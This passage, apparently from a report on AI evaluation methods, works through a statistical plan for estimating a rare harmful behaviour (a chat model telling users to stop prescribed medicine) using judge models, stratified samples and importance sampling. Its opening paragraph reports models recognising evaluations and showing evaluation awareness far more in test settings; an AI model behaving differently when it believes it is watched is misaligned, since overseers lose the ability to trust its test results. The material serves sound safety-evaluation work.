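Models may also behave differently when they classify a conversation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Replaying real conversations doesn't always solve the problem. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

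### A plan for a behaviour suspected near 10⁻⁵

Suppose a developer suspects its chat model tells users to stop taking prescribed medicine in about one reply in 100,000. An evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. **Define the rate.** The target is the average probability per reply over recent real conversations, with the product's own system prompt and decoding settings. Knowing it to within a factor of two or three is enough to decide on a fix.
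2. **Test the judge.** The judge catches 160 of 200 known harmful answers, so s is about 0.8. It wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000.
3. **Split the conversations.** About 2% of them mention prescribed medicine. The evaluator draws one reply to each of 100,000 of these conversations and to each of 600,000 others. Using each conversation once keeps the samples independent.
4. **Read every flagged reply.** If the suspicion is right and all the risk is in the first group, the rate there is 0.0005. The first group then contains about 50 harmful replies, of which the judge catches 40, plus ten false hits. The second group produces about 60 false hits. Reviewers read all 110 and confirm 40.
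5. **Calculate the rate.** The first group contributes 0.02 × 40/100,000/0.8 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The second group has no confirmed hits, so it contributes at most 0.98 × (3/600,000)/0.8, or about 0.6 × 10⁻⁵. The overall rate is therefore probably between 0.7 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, leaving aside the uncertainty in s.

In 700,000 replies to randomly chosen conversations, the judge would detect only five or six harmful ones, and the upper end of the interval would be about six times the lower end.

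Most of the samples go to the second group, where the evaluator expects to find nothing, because a small sample would leave that group's upper limit too high. With only 50,000 replies, the limit would be about 7 × 10⁻⁵, seven times the estimate for the first group. The evaluator would then know the rate in conversations about medicine but very little about the overall rate.

An evaluator who has the model's weights can use importance sampling to find the riskiest conversations and wordings. The evaluator can then confirm the high estimates by drawing a few hundred plain samples for each, as Angell and colleagues did with their paraphrases.

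Suppose the developer then retrains the model and the true rate falls to 10⁻⁷. A repeat of the test would probably find no harmful replies. The upper limit for the contribution from conversations about medicine would be about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, which supports a claim that the known problem has shrunk roughly tenfold. The limit on the overall rate would still be about 6 × 10⁻⁶, or 60 times the true rate. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁷ by plain sampling would take more than 35 million replies, none of them harmful. An importance sampling estimate would need far fewer replies, but the evaluator should report that it assumes the proposal covers the ways the retrained model can still fail.
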